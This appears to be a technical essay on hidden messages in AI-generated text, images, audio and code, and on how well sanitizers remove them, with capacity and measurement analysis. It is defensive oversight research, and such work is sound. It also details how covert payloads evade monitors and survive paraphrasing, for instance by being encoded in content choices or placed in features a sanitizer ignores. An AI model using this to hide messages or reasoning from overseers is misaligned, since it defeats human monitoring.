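# How well sanitizing AI outputs removes hidden messages from text, images, audio and code

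## Hidden messages in model outputs and the four ways to remove them

Steganography hides a message inside something that looks ordinary, such as a letter, photograph or recording, so that an onlooker doesn't know the message exists. Cryptography, by contrast, scrambles a message without hiding that there is one. The text, images, speech and programs that AI models generate are well suited to steganography because each output involves thousands of small choices that its reader has no reason to notice. A covert channel passes information through features of an output that are not meant to carry it. Sanitization defends against such channels by altering every output before it reaches the reader, to destroy any hidden message while keeping the useful content intact.

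Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories introduced the standard example of hidden messages in 1983. Two prisoners in separate cells want to plan an escape. The warden delivers their letters but reads them all, and will punish both prisoners at the first sign of a code, so they have to hide the plan in letters that look harmless. The story was partly a ruse to get academics to think about a problem that was then classified, according to Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) in *On The Limits of Steganography*. The United States and the Soviet Union planned to put sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors would report information such as the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to consider what else the other's equipment might secretly transmit.

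The prisoner who hides the plan is the sender, and the one who tries to read it is the receiver. The harmless letter is the cover, and the hidden plan is the payload, which researchers measure in bits. A passive warden only reads the letters. The older literature calls a warden who changes them before delivery an "active warden", and a sanitizer is a component that does the same to a model's outputs.

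Every covert channel needs a free choice, meaning a feature of the output that could be different without making the output less useful. *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes about the smallest channel possible, in which two different ciphertexts decrypt to the same approved message. The inspector decrypts whichever one arrives, finds the approved message and accepts it. The receiver learns one bit from which of the two ciphertexts was sent.

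Text, images, audio and code all offer choices that can carry a hidden message without noticeably changing the content. Anderson and Petitcolas tell of a postal censor who changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram. The reply asked whether father was dead or deceased, which suggests that the choice of synonym mattered. In an image, a brightness value of 142 looks the same as 143, so the lowest-order bit of each value can carry hidden data. A color image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has more than three million of these bits. In audio, echo hiding adds an echo after 0.5 milliseconds for a 0 and after 1.0 millisecond for a 1, and listeners mostly don't hear either. In code, a function that sums a list works the same whether the running total is named `total` or `acc`, and whether the loop is a `for` or a `while`. Those two choices make four equivalent programs, enough to encode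 two bits.

### Why detection is not enough

A censor can inspect each letter and stop the suspicious ones, which is detection, or alter every letter whether or not it looks suspicious, which is sanitization. Censors in the Second World War did both. According to *Provably Secure Steganography* (Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, 2002), they crossed out long strings of digits and in many cases also deleted innocent-looking sentences or whole paragraphs at random.

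Detection is the gentler of the two, since it leaves clean outputs alone. But a detector works by finding some statistical difference between outputs that carry a payload and outputs that don't, and a careful sender can remove the difference. The cryptographer Christian Cachin made this precise in 1998. Let C be the probability distribution of ordinary covers and S the distribution of covers with a payload inside. The relative entropy between them,

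D(C‖S) = Σ C(x) · log( C(x) / S(x) ),

with the sum running over all possible outputs x, is zero exactly when the two distributions are the same. A scheme that reaches zero is perfectly secure, and against it, as Wang and Moulin, in *Perfectly Secure Steganography*, put it, no statistical test can reliably detect the hidden message.

Hiding a message in human writing or photography without changing the statistical distribution was long only a theoretical possibility, because the sender would need to simulate that distribution perfectly. Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media* quotes Cachin as saying that for human text "this is not feasible". With generative models, however, a computer can calculate the output distribution. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and a separate program, the sampler, uses a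 random number to choose one. If four tokens each have a probability of one quarter, the sampler normally uses two random bits to choose among them. To hide a message, it uses two bits of the encrypted message instead. Encrypted bits look random, so each token still appears a quarter of the time, and a receiver with the key and the same model can work backward from the token to the bits. Real token probabilities are uneven, and the hard part of the research is handling this without changing the distribution.

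Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, solved that part for arbitrary cover distributions and tested the method on GPT-2 text, WaveRNN speech and images from an Image Transformer. The divergence they measured was no larger than the computer's rounding error, while three earlier methods did many orders of magnitude worse on realistic covers. The paper estimates that thirty seconds of synthetic voicemail could hide 225 kilobytes, but this should probably be kilobits. The speech model offers an average of 0.35 bits of randomness per sample at 24,000 samples a second, which limits thirty seconds to about 252,000 bits, or 31 kilobytes. Even 225 kilobits would hold several pages of text. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *SparSamp*, later reduced the computation enough that the technique can be added to text, image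 and audio generators by replacing only the sampler. Schroeder de Witt told Scientific American, in *AI Could Smuggle Secret Messages in Memes*, that an observer may still notice that a machine made the content but can't tell whether it contains a secret.

These proofs cover only a sender who controls the sampler and shares a key with the receiver. A model whose sampler has not been tampered with cannot run these schemes as written, and whatever it does instead might leave traces. A defender who relies on detection alone therefore assumes that nobody has tampered with the sampler. The schemes also apply to code in principle, since language models sample programs token by token like any other text, though strict syntax leaves fewer choices for each token.

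Perfect security is a guarantee only against a warden who inspects the output without altering it. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues assume that the output reaches the receiver unaltered, and call that assumption unrealistic in some settings. The assumption matters a great deal for text because each token's probabilities depend on all the tokens before it, so one changed word disrupts the receiver's calculation for everything after it. In *STEAD*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat detecting and tampering as separate abilities of the adversary, and judge that earlier provably secure text schemes, including SparSamp, withstand no tampering.

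A sanitizer can exploit this, but hiding schemes are becoming more robust. Hopper and colleagues proved in 2002, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a scheme can be both undetectable to a warden with limited computing power and robust to one with limited power to alter messages. STEAD tolerates some inserted, deleted and substituted tokens. In *PRoADS*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) hid 57,344 bits in ten-second audio clips with a scheme they present as provably secure. After MP3 compression at 64 kilobits per second, the bit error rate (the share of payload bits the receiver reads wrongly) was 0.15%, compared with 50% for pure guessing.

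### The four operations

Sanitizers draw on four basic operations: paraphrasing, re-encoding, compression and added noise. Each takes a different form in each medium.

| | Text | Images | Audio | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | Rewriting in other words | Resynthesis by a diffusion model or autoencoder | Resynthesis by a neural codec | Rewriting by a language model |
| Re-encoding | Converting to one standard set of characters and spaces | Opening and saving again, e.g. PNG to TIFF | Decoding and encoding again, e.g. WAV to FLAC | Parsing and printing with a formatter |
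| Compression | No standard lossy form; summarizing is closest | JPEG at lower quality | MP3 or AAC at a lower bitrate | No standard lossy form; stripping comments is closest |
| Added noise | Random synonym swaps or deletions | Small random changes to pixel values | Faint hiss, or samples dropped and doubled | Random variable names |

Paraphrasing keeps the meaning but changes the wording. In text, it replaces most of the tokens, so a payload that depends on exact tokens is lost. The nearest equivalent for images is resynthesis, in which a network reduces the image to a compact representation and the sanitizer replaces the original pixels with new ones generated from it. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, use diffusion models and an autoencoder in this way to attack image watermarks. For programs, *CLASP* (2025) describes rewriting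 by GPT-4o as "higher-level paraphrasing and reorganization". *MATRIX* (2026) tests a full rewrite by a model as well as three milder treatments of code: a formatter, random renaming of variables and a rule-based refactoring tool. The formatter belongs with re-encoding, since it changes only the layout.

Re-encoding decodes a file and encodes it again, in the same format or another. If both formats are lossless, every pixel or sound sample stays the same, but the container's metadata, internal block order and previous encoder settings are lost. A payload hidden in the pixels should therefore survive almost intact. *Robust Provably Secure Image Steganography via Latent Iterative Optimization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) supports this, reporting that the receiver read 98.8% of the bits correctly from a 32-bit TIFF file and 98.5% from a PNG. Most of the errors come from the receiver's imperfect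 reconstruction rather than the file format.

Lossy compression deletes detail that people are unlikely to see or hear, which is where hidden messages tend to be stored. Lossless compression, as in a zip file, removes nothing because opening the file reverses it. Anderson and Petitcolas argued early on that bits a sender can change without anyone noticing are redundant by definition, so an efficient enough compressor would remove them. Real compressors are far less efficient than that, and a sender can hide a message in the redundancy they leave. In tests by Li and colleagues, accuracy fell gradually from 96.8% at JPEG quality 90 to 92.7% at quality 70 and 88.2% at quality 50, with no point at which the channel closed. Saving a PNG as a JPEG both re-encodes and compresses the image, and the compression does nearly all the damage to the hidden message.

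Adding noise makes small random changes to the output, and it works only if the receiver can't undo them. If a sanitizer replaces the lowest-order bit of every pixel value with a random bit, it destroys any message stored there, because about half the bits the receiver reads are wrong. Noise can also change the timing of a recording. Anderson and Petitcolas deleted a few sound samples at random and duplicated about as many others, which shifted the recording by some tens of microseconds and disrupted a typical marking scheme. They could do this to one sample in 8,000 of a pure tone, or one in 500 of classical music, before anyone in the laboratory heard it. With better resampling, the limit for speech was one in 50.

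### Watermarks as evidence

Much of the evidence on these operations comes from watermarks, which are hidden marks that show where an output came from. Watermark designers usually want the mark to survive editing, so they test it against the same operations a sanitizer would use. Designers of covert schemes have had less reason to run such tests, because many of them assume the output will arrive unaltered. The engineering problem is much the same in both cases, since the hidden bits have to survive someone's attempts to remove them.

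A watermark can carry a message (multi-bit) or only show that it is present (zero-bit). Gesny and Giboulot treat a zero-bit mark as a detection problem and a multi-bit mark as a communication problem, and performance on the two can differ greatly. If 167 bits of a 256-bit image mark still match the expected message after heavy sanitization, the mark is plainly present, because an unmarked image would match that well less than once in a million tries. Yet more than a third of the message is wrong. In tests on text with 32-bit messages in 200 tokens, *WeaveMark* (2026) recovered the whole message 71% of the time and a rival called BiMark 19%, although the two were about equally good at showing that a mark was there. A zero-bit mark that survives sanitization therefore reveals little about the length of message that could get through. Most of the literature studies zero-bit marks, and *Fundamental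 Trade-Offs in Multi-Bit Watermarking of Stochastic Processes* (2026) describes work on multi-bit marks as sparse by comparison.

*Every Bit, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) points out that earlier papers usually report multi-bit message accuracy for text already known to carry a mark. This is a serious gap for tracing AI text on the open web, but it is about right for a covert channel, since the receiver normally knows where to look.

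If a multi-bit watermark's message is still readable after sanitizing, at least that many bits can pass through the sanitizer. This lower bound is firm, but it applies only to the sanitizer tested and the bits the receiver actually recovers. Image watermarks now have nominal payloads of 100, 256 and even 1,024 bits, but these are only upper limits on what the marks deliver after damage. *RoCoMark* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its code watermark keeps 75.3% of its bits correct when language models rewrite the program, so the usable message is shorter than the embedded one, by an amount that depends on capacity formulas. The sanitizer tested may also have been weak. In *Multi-Channel Spread-Spectrum Code Watermarking* (2026), 32.8% of marks survived a rewrite by GPT-3.5-turbo. In the surviving files, the model had often renamed only some variables or restructured the program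 around the old names, so a stronger rewriter would have removed more marks.

A watermark that disappears is much weaker evidence, because it shows only that one scheme failed. Another may survive the same operation almost intact. Yan and colleagues ran several schemes through the same 64-kilobit MP3 compression with the same 57,344-bit payload. One earlier scheme got 8.31% of the bits wrong, or nearly 4,800, while theirs got about 86 wrong. The contrast is starker in images. Almost any simple filter destroys a payload in the lowest-order pixel bits, but when Gesny and Giboulot tried ordinary processing of pixel values on three robust image watermarks, only JPEG at quality 5, which visibly ruins the picture, defeated the detectors. Testing a sanitizer on low-order bits alone would therefore wrongly suggest that mild compression is enough.

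Watermarks are also an imperfect stand-in for a covert sender, and tests on them can underestimate or overestimate how much such a sender could get through. A watermark has to work on any content, while a covert sender can choose convenient covers, spread a payload over many outputs and change methods after learning how the sanitizer works. That sender may get more through than any published watermark. But a watermark can leave statistical traces, since everyone involved may know it is there. A sender who must also avoid detection can't leave traces as freely and may have to send fewer bits.

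## Deciding what each kind of output has to keep

A sanitizer may alter anything the output's user doesn't need, so its builder must first state what the user does need. Fisk, Fisk and colleagues (2003), who were building a firewall against hidden messages in network traffic, called this requirement minimal requisite fidelity in *Eliminating steganography in internet traffic with active wardens*. It means fidelity to the original that is high enough for users to accept but low enough to destroy covert communication. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2001) described the approach as reducing the fidelity of every possible carrier (this literature's word for a cover) to that level, instead of waiting to detect something suspicious.

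Sometimes no version of an output is both acceptable and safe. For example, a sender can hide a message in a summary by choosing which facts to include. Any change that destroys the message then also changes the summary's content.

What an output has to keep also depends on who or what uses it. JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange labeled values, such as `"city": "Los Angeles"`. The order of the labels, called keys, makes no difference to a program that looks values up by key, but it might matter to a person reading the same record. In *RFC 8785*, Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman define a standard form of JSON that sorts the keys. They concede that an address record then starts with the street and puts the person's name third, which is harder for people to follow. Someone who needs only the words from a recording of speech could accept a transcript, which would remove anything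 hidden in the sound of the voice.

One way to judge whether a sanitized output is acceptable is to score how well its user performs a task with it. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, define the usable information in a message as the best expected score with the message minus the best expected score without it. They use this to detect hidden messages, by comparing a receiver who can decode them with a similar agent who can't. A sanitizer's builder could use it to measure the damage sanitization does. Suppose a summary raises the share of questions that readers answer correctly from 40% to 90%, and the sanitized summary raises it only to 80%. Sanitization has then removed a fifth of the summary's usable information.

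### Structured and unstructured carriers

Fisk and colleagues divide carriers by what limits the changes a sanitizer can make. A structured carrier has objective rules for what each part means. Their example is TCP/IP, the protocols computers use to exchange data over the internet. An unstructured carrier, such as a photograph, has no such rules, so human perception sets the limit. *On Importance of Steganographic Cost For Network Steganography* (Mazurczyk, Wendzel and colleagues, 2014) makes the same distinction from the sender's side. Someone hiding data in media has to fool human senses, while someone hiding it in network traffic has to fool devices.

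Noise is safe in a photograph because nearby values look alike, but in a data packet they can mean unrelated things. Web servers normally receive requests on port 80, and a packet addressed to port 81 reaches a different program or none. Similarly, changing `<` to `>` in a program reverses a test, and deleting a bracket can stop the program from running.

But a sanitizer can also use the same strict rules to identify which parts it can change without damaging the output. Mazurczyk, Wendzel and colleagues (2018) explain in *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* that network sanitizers, known as traffic normalizers, can set unused, reserved and padding bits to zero and reorder parts of packet headers. Fisk and colleagues conclude that known rules give high assurance that a warden can completely eliminate "certain" covert channels in structured carriers. The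 Los Alamos page made the same claim about "any" covert channel, which is too strong. In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) describes a sanitizer for everything an AI agent sends out, and points out that the agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

Most real outputs mix the two types. *A Generic Taxonomy for Steganography Methods* (Wendzel, Caviglione and colleagues, 2025) identifies the same few hiding places in text, digital media and network traffic: the value of an element, its low-order bits, the number of elements, their order, and redundancy in the content. A text document can have low-order bits too, in its font color. A web page can carry a message in the order of an image tag's attributes, or in whether it marks bold text with `<b>` or `<strong>`. A builder therefore has to list free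 choices feature by feature. Mazurczyk and colleagues warn that if a sanitizer's rules never change, a sender and receiver can probe it, find a feature it ignores, and move the message there.

### Fixing, redrawing and coarsening

A choice among n acceptable options can carry at most log₂ n hidden bits, and the bits from independent choices add up. A sanitizer can always pick the same option, pick one at random, or merge similar options so that fewer remain.

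Fixing a choice, or canonicalization, replaces every acceptable form with the same one. Bray (2017), in *RFC 8259*, defines a JSON object as an unordered collection, so its keys can come in any order. Eight keys have 8! = 40,320 possible orders, which gives

log₂ 40,320 ≈ 15.3 bits.

At that rate, nine such objects are enough to leak a 128-bit encryption key. Sorting each object's keys leaves only one possible order, which carries log₂ 1 = 0 bits. In Metere's tests, fixing the key order left the receiver with no measurable information.

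Sorting JSON keys is safe only if their order doesn't matter. Bray notes that some JSON libraries show key order to the software that calls them, so a program could come to depend on it. JSON lists are ordered by definition, and the standard form that Rundgren and colleagues define must preserve that order. If a model returns eight equally good search results as a list, their order can still hide 15.3 bits. The standard form also standardizes spacing and number formatting, so `4.50` becomes `4.5`, but it forbids changes to the text inside quotation marks, so invisible characters there remain unless another step removes them.

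Canonicalization also fails if equivalent inputs lead to different outputs. A sender with a batch of N distinguishable images can hide up to log₂(N!) bits in their order. Metere proposes sorting the images by their SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length fingerprint computed from a file's contents, and counts the remaining capacity as zero unless someone defeats the hash function. That seems too optimistic. Two versions of an image can look identical but have different hashes, so a sender who controls the pixels still has some influence over the order. It would be safer for the sanitizer to shuffle the images randomly, as long as the user doesn't need the original order.

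Redrawing a choice at random works when several options are acceptable and none is the obvious standard. For example, in "The team began a big study that was hard to finish," the writer could have used "started" for "began", "large" for "big", "difficult" for "hard" and "complete" for "finish". These four pairs give 2⁴ = 16 versions, or 4 bits. If the sanitizer flips a fair coin for each pair, all 16 versions are equally likely whatever the sender wrote, so the receiver learns nothing from the word choices. The sender must not be able to predict or influence the coin flips.

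The sanitizer also has to redraw every pair. If it treats a random half of them, the receiver reads the untouched half correctly and guesses right on half of the rest, for an accuracy of 75%. By repeating each bit often enough, the sender can still get a message through. Metere gives the general rule as

accuracy = 0.5 + 0.5 × (share of values left untouched),

and one of Metere's image tests matches it closely. The sanitizer coarsened one randomly chosen color channel out of three in each pixel, leaving two thirds of the values untouched. A receiver reading the lowest bit of the blue channel was right 83.3% of the time.

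Some choices are random by design, and the natural way to sanitize them is to make them again at random. Wendzel and colleagues list hash values and printed cryptographic keys among the random-looking strings that can hide a message in text. A version 4 UUID, a common random identifier, has 122 random bits, about eight times as many as the order of eight keys can encode. A sanitizer can replace the UUID with a new one everywhere it appears in the output, unless something outside the output already refers to the old one.

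Coarsening suits values that the user needs only approximately. A color image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has 3,145,728 color values, each with 256 levels. Reducing these to 64 evenly spaced levels removes two bits of information from each value, or about 6.3 million bits in total, and changes no value by more than 2 out of 255. Metere tried several settings on a test image. With 128 levels, a receiver reading the lowest bit did no better than chance, but one reading the second-lowest bit still made no errors. With 64 levels, neither did better than chance.

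Metere acknowledges that a sender can respond by hiding the message in the third-lowest bit instead. Going down to 32 levels would remove that bit too, but the change would be borderline visible in bright and mid-tone areas, which puts it at the limit set by the picture's minimal requisite fidelity.

Coarsening usually lets some hidden information through, because the receiver can still tell the remaining levels apart. For example, a sender can encode bits by making each image slightly lighter or darker overall. The sanitizer can't give every image the same average brightness without ruining some of them, so Metere rounds the average to one of eight levels. This limits the channel to log₂ 8 = 3 bits per image, so 43 images could still leak a 128-bit key. Rounding to two levels would lower the limit to 1 bit per image.

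### What to expect from each medium

Text, images, audio and code all have some features that a sanitizer can fix exactly and some that it has to leave unchanged. They differ mostly in the features that fall between these two groups.

| | Fix | Redraw | Coarsen | Leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Invisible characters, look-alike letters, spacing | Wording and sentence structure | Precision of numbers | Facts, arguments, recommendations |
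| Images | Metadata and file layout | Fine texture, by resynthesis | Pixel values, overall brightness | What the picture shows |
| Audio | Metadata and file layout | Fine detail of the sound, by resynthesis | Sounds too quiet to notice | Words, melody, usually the speaker's voice |
| Code | Layout, names of local variables | Random identifiers, some equivalent constructions | Almost nothing | Behavior, usually the algorithm |

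The characters in a text are structured, but its meaning is not. A sanitizer can delete invisible characters and replace a Cyrillic "о" in an English word with the identical-looking Latin "o" without the reader seeing any difference. Metere treats invisible characters as having no legitimate use in an agent's text, which is roughly true of English. But Persian spelling uses an invisible character to keep certain letters from joining, and some emoji need one to combine several symbols into one picture. The list of characters to delete therefore has to depend on the language.

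Wording can hide much more than a list of synonyms suggests. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* describes a model trained to hide roughly 1.8 bits in each token. At that rate, a 20-token sentence would hold about 36 bits, compared with 4 for the four synonym pairs above. A fixed list of substitutions can't cover all the word choices that could carry those bits, but a complete rewrite by another model might.

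A rewrite that preserves meaning cannot remove a message encoded in that meaning. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) gives the example of a review that can open with either a strength or a weakness. Both openings are truthful and common, and the choice between them carries one bit. Krzyzanowski, Arcuschin and colleagues argue more generally in *Hand and Brain* that paraphrasing leaves a payload intact if the sender encodes it in what a model chooses to do, such as which story to write or which algorithm to use.

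On this basis, canonicalizing text should remove character-level payloads completely, and thorough paraphrasing should remove nearly all payloads in the wording. Light editing should leave part of them. Payloads in the content should survive, but each choice of content carries only a few bits, so a long message would need many outputs.

Images should behave differently because there is no rule for deciding when two photographs are equivalent. A sanitizer can discard metadata with certainty, but it has to estimate how much change to the pixels a viewer will accept. A sender can make the same estimate and spread a payload across many pixels in changes about as large as the sanitizer's. Payloads in the lowest bits should therefore disappear without visible damage, while robust ones should degrade gradually as compression or noise gets stronger, and some should survive even after the picture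 is too degraded to use. Resynthesis should do better because it replaces fine detail that compression only coarsens, but it can't remove a message carried by what the picture shows.

Audio should follow a similar pattern, with human hearing as the limit. A sanitizer can remove frequencies above or below the range of hearing without affecting the listener. It can also remove many quiet sounds within that range because of masking, in which a loud tone hides a quieter one close to it in frequency. MPEG compression, which includes MP3, already uses masking. But Anderson and Petitcolas note that a mark can be just loud enough to survive compression and still be too quiet to hear. Compression alone should therefore leave a usable channel. Resynthesis should remove more, particularly from speech, where many listeners need only the words and a recognizable voice. Music gives the sanitizer less freedom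 because listeners often want the fine detail.

Code has the most exact rules of the four, because a program's meaning is what it does when it runs. Ideal canonicalization would give all programs that do the same thing the same form, but no algorithm can do this for every program. For any program P, a program that runs P silently and then prints "done" behaves the same as one that just prints "done" exactly when P eventually stops. Comparing their canonical forms would show whether the two are equivalent, and therefore whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

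A practical sanitizer can still standardize details that it can prove are harmless to change, such as indentation and the names of local variables. Which changes are harmless also depends on who uses the code. Renaming variables to `v1` and `v2` doesn't affect how a program runs, but a programmer who has to maintain it needs descriptive names.

Sanitizing should therefore be more all-or-nothing for code than for images. A formatter should completely erase a payload hidden in the layout but leave one hidden in the variable names intact. Consistent renaming should erase the payload in the names, but payloads in the program's structure should survive both steps. A language model can also rewrite the structure, but it may introduce errors, and a message hidden in the choice of algorithm will survive if the new version uses the same one.

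## Measuring how much of a hidden message survives

To find out how much a sanitizer removes, a tester has to send real hidden messages through it and try to read them afterward. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, designed such a test for paraphrasing. A sender hides a random string of bits in an answer, a paraphraser rewrites the answer, a receiver tries to recover the string, and a judge scores the answer's quality before and after. With a few additions, the same test works for any medium:

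1. Build a working encoder and decoder for each channel, and check that the receiver can read the payload when there is no sanitizer. Otherwise a broken encoder looks like a successful defense. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *StegoGuard-LM*, planned 480 hidden messages and tested only the 423 that they could build and decode perfectly beforehand.
2. Draw each payload bit at random, with 0 and 1 equally likely. If nine bits in ten are 0, a decoder that always answers 0 is right 90% of the time without reading anything.
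3. Sanitize the encoded outputs and a matching set of clean ones, which carry no payload.
4. Decode the results and compare them with the payloads.
5. Estimate how many bits of information survived.
6. Score the usefulness of both sets before and after sanitizing.

Checking the clean outputs shows how much the sanitizer degrades content for ordinary users, and checking the encoded ones shows whether the payload disappeared only because the content did. Anwar and colleagues tested a paraphraser told to disrupt every possible hidden channel in summaries of loan applications. The paraphraser also damaged content that mattered to the loan decision in 12% to 24% of the summaries, depending on the channel. If a receiver's accuracy falls in such a test, the damaged content may be part of the reason.

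Averages can hide this damage when they include unchanged responses. Dimgba and Williams found an average similarity of 0.987 between 48 clean responses and the versions their system delivered, but the system did not change 32 of them. The average for the 16 it rewrote was 0.960.

### From error rates to bits

Let X be a bit that the sender hides and Y the bit that the receiver reads. Their mutual information is the number of bits that Y reveals about X:

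I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) · log₂( p(x,y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ).

The sum runs over the four combinations of sent and received values, and p(x,y) is the probability of each combination. If the received bit is independent of the sent one, p(x,y) equals p(x) · p(y), so every logarithm is zero and the total is zero. If the receiver always reads the bit correctly and both values are equally likely, the total is 1 bit.

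The capacity of a channel is the highest mutual information that a sender can achieve by choosing how often to send each value. Claude Shannon proved in 1948 that, with a suitable error-correcting code, a sender can transmit at any rate below capacity with as few errors as desired. The simplest noisy channel is the binary symmetric channel, which flips each bit independently with probability p. Its capacity is

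1 − h(p), where h(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

The function h is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event. Capacity is 1 bit per position when p is 0, about 0.53 when p is 10%, and 0 when p is 50%.

A bit error rate of 45% still leaves about 0.0072 bits of information per embedded bit, since h(0.45) is about 0.9928, even though the rate is close to the 50% expected by chance. Over 100,000 positions, that is about 720 bits, enough for five 128-bit encryption keys. Even a simple repetition code can recover some of this information. If the sender repeats each bit 1,001 times and the receiver takes the majority, fewer than one in a thousand decoded bits will be wrong. This method delivers 99 bits over 100,000 positions, and better codes come closer to 720.

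An error rate that is harmless in a short text can be serious in an image. At this rate, a text with 100 usable word choices would carry 0.7 bits, while a color image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, which has about three million values, would carry about 22,700 bits, or 2.8 kilobytes. As the error rate approaches 50%, capacity shrinks with the square of the remaining distance, so an error rate of 49% would still leave room for about 900 bits in the image. A bit error rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many positions each output has for hidden bits and how many outputs the sender can produce.

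### How each measure can mislead

Dimgba and Williams report three measures of recovery. Exact recovery is the share of payloads that the receiver reads without error. Their version of bit accuracy is the share of payload bits that arrive correctly, with missing bits counted as wrong. Decoder output coverage is the number of bits the decoder returns, right or wrong, divided by the payload's length. The table compares these measures with the mutual information for a random 30-bit payload in six simple cases.

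| What happens to the payload | Exact recovery | Bit accuracy | Coverage | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bit flips 10% of the time | 4% | 90% | 100% | 15.9 bits |
| Half the payloads arrive whole, the rest as random bits | 50% | 75% | 100% | 14.0 bits |
| The last six bits never arrive | 0% | 80% | 80% | 24 bits |
| Every bit always flips | 0% | 0% | 100% | 30 bits |
| All 30 bits flip together, half the time | 50% | 50% | 100% | 29 bits |
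| The receiver gets 30 random bits | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0 bits |

Counting only exact recoveries leaves out messages that arrive with a few errors, even though the sender can add an error-correcting code that lets the receiver repair them. In *StegaStamp*, Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019) hid 100 bits in each picture, then photographed the pictures in print or on screens. Their decoder read 98.7% of the bits correctly across 1,890 photographs. If the errors were independent, all 100 bits would be correct in only about 27% of the photographs. But when the researchers used the 100 bits for a 56-bit message and an error-correcting code, they could recover the message perfectly, even from handheld video.

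Bit accuracy is misleading when errors follow a pattern. In one of Anwar and colleagues' channels, a model hid one bit in each loan summary by using only "employment" or only "job". After the more aggressive paraphrase, the decoder was right 38% of the time, which the paper counts as the largest removal among its six channels. But a receiver who reversed the decoder's answers would be right 62% of the time. The paraphraser may have been swapping one word for the other, which doesn't remove the message.

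The accuracy expected from chance depends on the number of possible answers. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, tested a scheme that hides three bits in each sentence by suggesting one of eight colors. After paraphrasing, the decoder named the right color 54.8% of the time. That accuracy would be close to useless for a single bit, where guessing gives 50%, but it is more than four times the 12.5% expected from guessing among eight colors.

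A decoder can return many bits even when none of the hidden message has survived. After Dimgba and Williams rewrote texts that hid bits in the choice of tokens, the decoder still returned some bits, but only 469 of the 946 they could compare were correct (49.6%), about what guessing would give. A tester who counts missing bits as wrong guesses makes the opposite error and underestimates how much survived. *Robust Coverless Linguistic Steganography via Sentence Embedding Space with Global Resynchronization* (2026) does something similar by counting each missing bit as a coin flip, then multiplying the raw payload by 1 − h(error rate), where h is the binary entropy function. If a fifth of the bits are missing and the rest are correct, this gives an error rate of 10% and a surviving share of 53%, although a receiver who knows which bits are missing has 80%.

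Mutual information avoids these problems only if the tester calculates it for the whole payload. In the fifth row of the table, each bit alone is right half the time and carries no information, yet the receiver is missing only one bit of information, which is whether the whole payload has been flipped. A more common version of this problem occurs in text. If a paraphraser deletes one word that carried a bit, every later bit moves up a place, and a position-by-position comparison shows errors near 50% from there on, even though most of the payload is still there in the right order. Nobody has found an exact formula for the capacity of a channel that deletes bits at random places.

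### Errors from small tests

A small test finds information even in a channel that carries none. By luck, the receiver will be right slightly more or slightly less than half the time, and mutual information counts a deviation in either direction as a signal. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives the average excess for r possible sent values, s possible received values and n samples. In bits, it is approximately

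(r − 1)(s − 1) / (2n · ln 2).

For single bits this is 0.72/n. With 100 test bits, a completely closed channel appears to carry 0.0072 bits on average, which is also the true capacity of a channel with a 45% error rate.

The Miller–Madow correction subtracts this excess. Metere applies it and sets negative results to zero. Metere also objects to the common shortcut of putting the measured accuracy into 1 − h, because its result almost never reaches zero. But uncorrected mutual information has the same average excess as the shortcut unless the decoder always gives the same answer, so most of the improvement comes from the correction.

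Even after the average is corrected, estimates still vary from test to test. With 100 test bits and a true error rate of 45%, the corrected estimate is zero or below about half the time, and a tester would then report complete removal. A tester needs about 800 independent bits to have an 80% chance of detecting a 45% error rate at the usual 5% significance level, and about 20,000 to detect a 49% error rate. Bits from one document tend to fail together, so in practice the test must be larger. Dimgba and Williams allow for this by resampling whole groups of related texts when they calculate uncertainty.

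The correction also fails when there are many possible values and few samples. In *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026), which measures information inside neural networks, the correction turned an average estimate of 2.59 bits into −1.15 bits, although mutual information can't be negative. Setting negative results to zero would make them look like perfect sanitization. For example, if a sender hides whole bytes, which have 256 possible values, and a tester collects 5,000 of them, the correction is 9.4 bits. That is more than the 8 bits a byte can hold, so even an untouched channel would get a negative result and be scored as zero.

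A tester can't estimate the mutual information of a whole 30-bit payload by counting outcomes, because there are more than a billion possible payloads. *Does Dirichlet Prior Smoothing Solve the Shannon Entropy Estimation Problem?* (2015) shows that estimates from simple counts are reliable only when samples far outnumber possible values. A test with a few hundred payloads therefore needs a different method.

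### Estimating capacity from whole messages

Roger and Greenblatt's shortcut uses only f, the frequency with which the receiver recovers an entire n-bit payload. They assume that a payload either arrives intact or gets scrambled so thoroughly that every wrong message is equally likely. The receiver then has h(f) bits of uncertainty about whether the message is right. If it is wrong, any of the other 2ⁿ − 1 messages could be the true one. Subtracting both from the payload gives

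C = n − h(f) − (1 − f) · log₂(2ⁿ − 1).

For long payloads, this estimate is close to f times n. If a 30-bit payload arrives whole one time in 20, the estimate is 1.2 bits.

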